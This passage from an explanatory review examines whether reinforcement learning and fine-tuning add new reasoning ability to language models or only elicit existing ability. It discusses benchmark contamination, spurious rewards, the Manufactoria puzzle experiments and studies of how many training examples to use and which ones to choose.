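Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 problems. The models could not complete any problems from the last two tests, which appeared after Qwen2.5's release. This contrast is strong evidence of contamination. The models behind LIMO and the sail-problem experiment belong to the same family, so their MATH500 scores need the same caution.

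Contamination also weakens the pass@k evidence. Given enough samples, a base model that has memorised a solution will produce it with valid steps, so even reading the solutions by hand won't reveal the contamination. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1-8B, which shows much less sign of having memorised these tests, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole result.

To test reinforcement learning on problems that no model had seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Many answers have long decimals and a model almost never gets every digit right, so they gave partial credit:

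reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b the right one. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,586.4, it earns about 0.8. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 expressions of one length, either five or ten steps, and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards raised its average score above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step expressions and none on the ten-step ones, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct did not surpass its own best of 16 attempts even with correct rewards.

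Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that this training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The arithmetic test doesn't quite prove this explanation, because being new to the model isn't the only way long decimal calculations differ from competition problems. Wu and colleagues report that the model typically gives tokens in the ten-step calculations a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has no consistent effect. Random rewards might therefore fail on any task where the model is unsure, whether or not it has memorised the answers.

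A better comparison is between older and newer competition problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, most of the gains from random rewards disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. But memorised mathematics can't be the only cause, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also improved Llama on two kinds of logic task. In all three explanations, the model had the useful answers or habits before training began.

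### Habits that a model needs beforehand

The differences between Qwen and Llama may also come from how the models work through problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave small models from both families the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. It already tended to check its results and backtrack from failed approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Two other useful habits were setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target.

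Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well if they showed the habits. This fits the s1 results, since many of the training solutions there were wrong too.

"Elicitation" describes only part of this. The examples taught Llama a way of working that it had seldom used, and reinforcement learning could then use arithmetic the model already knew. Developers can also teach these habits earlier. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen models did.

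A base model may also have such habits but rarely show them. When Yue and colleagues sampled 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems from a base model, the correct solutions they selected tended to be long and to include reflection on the model's own work.

### Problems the model never solved before

To show that training can add a procedure, researchers need problems that the untrained model can't solve even in many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a tape if it contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue,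 blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because a program earned a reward only if it handled every test tape correctly, and when all attempts in a group fail, all the advantages are zero.

Sun and colleagues got past this in two stages:

1. They first rewarded each program for the share of test tapes it handled correctly. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with under 1% of programs fully correct.
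2. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, still fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving the held-out puzzles almost 100% of the time.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it doesn't fit the usual definition, because the model was failing on its training puzzles as well. The jump looks more like the end of a long search. The formula from the sail-problem experiment gives a single success in 16 attempts at a puzzle an advantage of about +3.9, so training strongly reinforces it. That makes further successes more likely, and improvement can speed up once the first useful solutions appear.

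The training set had only 742 puzzles, so a model can learn a new procedure from a fairly small number of problems. But it needed many attempts. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so the model wrote about 346,000 programs in the 450 steps of near-failure alone. Unlike the examples in LIMO, the puzzles came without worked solutions, so the model had to find its own.

It is debatable how new the procedure was. The prompt explained the programming language, and recognising a sequence one symbol at a time is a standard computer science exercise that the model had probably seen in pretraining. Sun and colleagues reply that the game's very limited set of instructions requires unusual strategies. Even if all the parts were familiar, the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to succeeding almost every time, which is hard to describe as merely becoming more reliable.

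The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the partial credit, but only if they were related to the target puzzles. Practice recognising repeated patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while equally difficult practice reading colours as binary numbers did not.

In a second experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on 1,000 problems of each of six kinds, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. After training, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that paired these kinds in ways it had not seen, compared with almost none before. But its success rate fell below 10% on the hardest variants, and stayed near zero on qualitatively different problems, such as finding starting positions that make a ball repeat its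 path exactly.

Better scores can also come from shortcuts. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied two problems, each with a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb. A high success rate on one type of problem therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a general method.

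### Training at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang and colleagues used their artificial word problems to work out when reinforcement learning adds ability and when it only makes a model more reliable. After pretraining on problems of up to ten operations, their 100-million-weight model could sometimes solve problems of 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never problems of 15 to 20. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in separate runs, each using 200,000 samples at a different level of difficulty.

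On problems of up to ten operations, training improved pass@1 but not pass@128, however hard the training problems were. On longer problems, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in training. Training on easier problems taught the model little that was new, and problems of 17 to 20 operations were too hard for it to earn enough rewards.

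Lucky guesses can't explain these gains, because the steps had to be right as well as the answer. The model was still using operations it had learned in pretraining, but in longer chains. Zhang and colleagues also compared the structure of its solutions in an unfamiliar story with those in the familiar one. It mostly reused familiar structures on short problems and produced more new structures on longer problems.

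This could reconcile the studies. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found no new ability. Sun and colleagues used puzzles that the model could not solve at first, but partial credit helped it improve enough to earn some complete rewards. The explanation is plausible but hard to check for commercial models, whose pretraining data is rarely public.

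Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves on some later ones, and choosing again as it improves. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers also raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on the problems of 15 to 20 operations. A small set of problems might teach a model a lot if they are just beyond what it can do reliably, but the right set will change as the model learns.

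### When a smaller training set is better

Fine-tuning lets researchers study the effect of quantity more directly, by comparing models trained on different numbers of examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects the following results from other studies of Qwen2.5-32B. The sets of 114,000 and 1 million examples come from the OpenThoughts project, whose models are called OpenThinker.

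| Training examples | AIME 2024, all problems | AIME, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million (OpenThoughts) | – | 64.9% |

In the middle column, the model trained on 1,000 chosen examples does as well as the one trained on the 59,000 from which Muennighoff and colleagues picked them, but not clearly better. The 1,000-example model scored 56.7% with the trick of adding "Wait" and 50.0% without it. If the 59,000-example model was scored without the trick, it solved one more problem than the 1,000-example model did under the same conditions.

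On the hard problems, more data kept helping. The first 1,000 examples added 27 points, the next 9,000 another 24, and the following 990,000 only 13. However, 114,000 OpenThoughts examples did worse than 10,000 from another source, though only part of the OpenThoughts set is mathematics. Because the sets differ in so many ways, the table supports a general benefit from more data but not a precise scaling law.

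The improvement on hard problems doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned new mathematics. The untrained model's average success rate on these problems was 1%, but the average doesn't show how its successes were distributed. If its success rate were 1% on every problem, its pass@128 would be 72%. If it occasionally solved one or two problems and never solved the rest, its pass@128 would be low.

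Dohmatob and colleagues explain when to discard data with a simple mathematical model. Each example is a long list of random numbers, and its true label depends on which side of a boundary it falls. The training labels come from a second boundary, the generator, which may be tilted relative to the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the share of wrong labels is

arccos(ρ)/π

so a ρ of 0.9 means that about 14% of the training labels are wrong. A third boundary, the pruner, determines which examples to keep. The hard examples are those close to the pruner's boundary, and the easy ones are far from it.

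In theory, it is better to keep the hard examples when the generator and pruner are both accurate and data is plentiful. Examples near the boundary help locate it, whereas distant ones would have the same label even if it moved slightly. When the generator is inaccurate but the pruner is good, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the wrong labels are concentrated near the true boundary. In simulations that kept either hard or random examples, discarding data helped only when the dataset was large and the generator accurate. Otherwise, it was best to keep everything.

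Dohmatob and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the base model as the generator. They argue that it is accurate on most AIME problems, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but inaccurate on the hardest ones, where it needs more data. The analogy is loose because the generator labels the training data in the theory, whereas stronger models wrote the solutions in LIMO and s1. The theory also describes a linear classifier, which isn't pretrained and doesn't reason in steps. It shows that neither "less is more" nor "more is more" can hold in general, but developers can't use it to calculate how many worked solutions they need.

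### Matching the solutions to the model

How useful an example is also depends on how much it differs from what the model would write itself. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems from two larger models. They then trained a student model on either the solution to each problem that it had given the highest probability or the one it had given the lowest. The high-probability solutions are close to what the student could already produce, so the low-probability ones are a better test of whether it can learn something new.

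After one pass through the data, the familiar solutions gave better results on nearly all of the ten tests for students with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. After five passes, the familiar solutions were still better overall for students with up to 4 billion weights, but the unfamiliar ones were ahead on six of ten tests for the 7-billion-weight student and nine of ten for the 8-billion-weight one. Between the first and fifth passes, the 8-billion-weight student's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 43.3% with the unfamiliar solutions and from 36.7% to 40.0% with the familiar ones.

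Small student models trained on unfamiliar solutions tended to copy the surface features of those solutions. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over. Dang and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from solutions less like their own, given enough time.

However, the larger students' scores differ only modestly, and each is the best of up to 20 saved copies of the model, which favours lucky results. The 7-billion-parameter student was a mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 series, while the 8-billion-parameter student was a newer Qwen3 model, so better pretraining may explain some of what Dang and colleagues attribute to capacity.

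Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More by Training Less*, took the reduction of training data much further. For each step of a worked solution, their method has the teacher continue from that point several times and measures how uncertain the outcome is:

uncertainty = 4p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Uncertainty is highest, at 1, when half of them succeed. The method keeps the solutions with the highest average uncertainty and concentrates training on those the student predicts worst.

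In the most extreme case, training used roughly 110 presentations of examples, 0.22% of the number in three passes through the full set of about 17,000. Qwen3.5-4B then scored 90.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.3% after training on the full set. But the model already scored 73.8% before this training, so the full set was a weak comparison, as NuminaMath was for LIMO. On AIME 2025, training on the full set lowered the score from 65.6% to 56.7%. The saving also leaves out the computation of the teacher, which had to continue a large number of solutions from many points before the student's training began.

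In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used a teacher weaker than its students. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.3% on AIME 2024, but training on 5% of its verified solutions raised Qwen3.5-4B from 73.8% to 83.3% and the larger Qwen3-14B from 76.0% to 86.7%. A teacher that solves far fewer problems than its students is unlikely to have taught them new mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability they already had. The size of the gain is less certain. The test has 30 problems, so Qwen3.5-4B's 73.8% before training must be an average over several runs, while its 83.3% after training is exactly 25 problems and may come from a single run.
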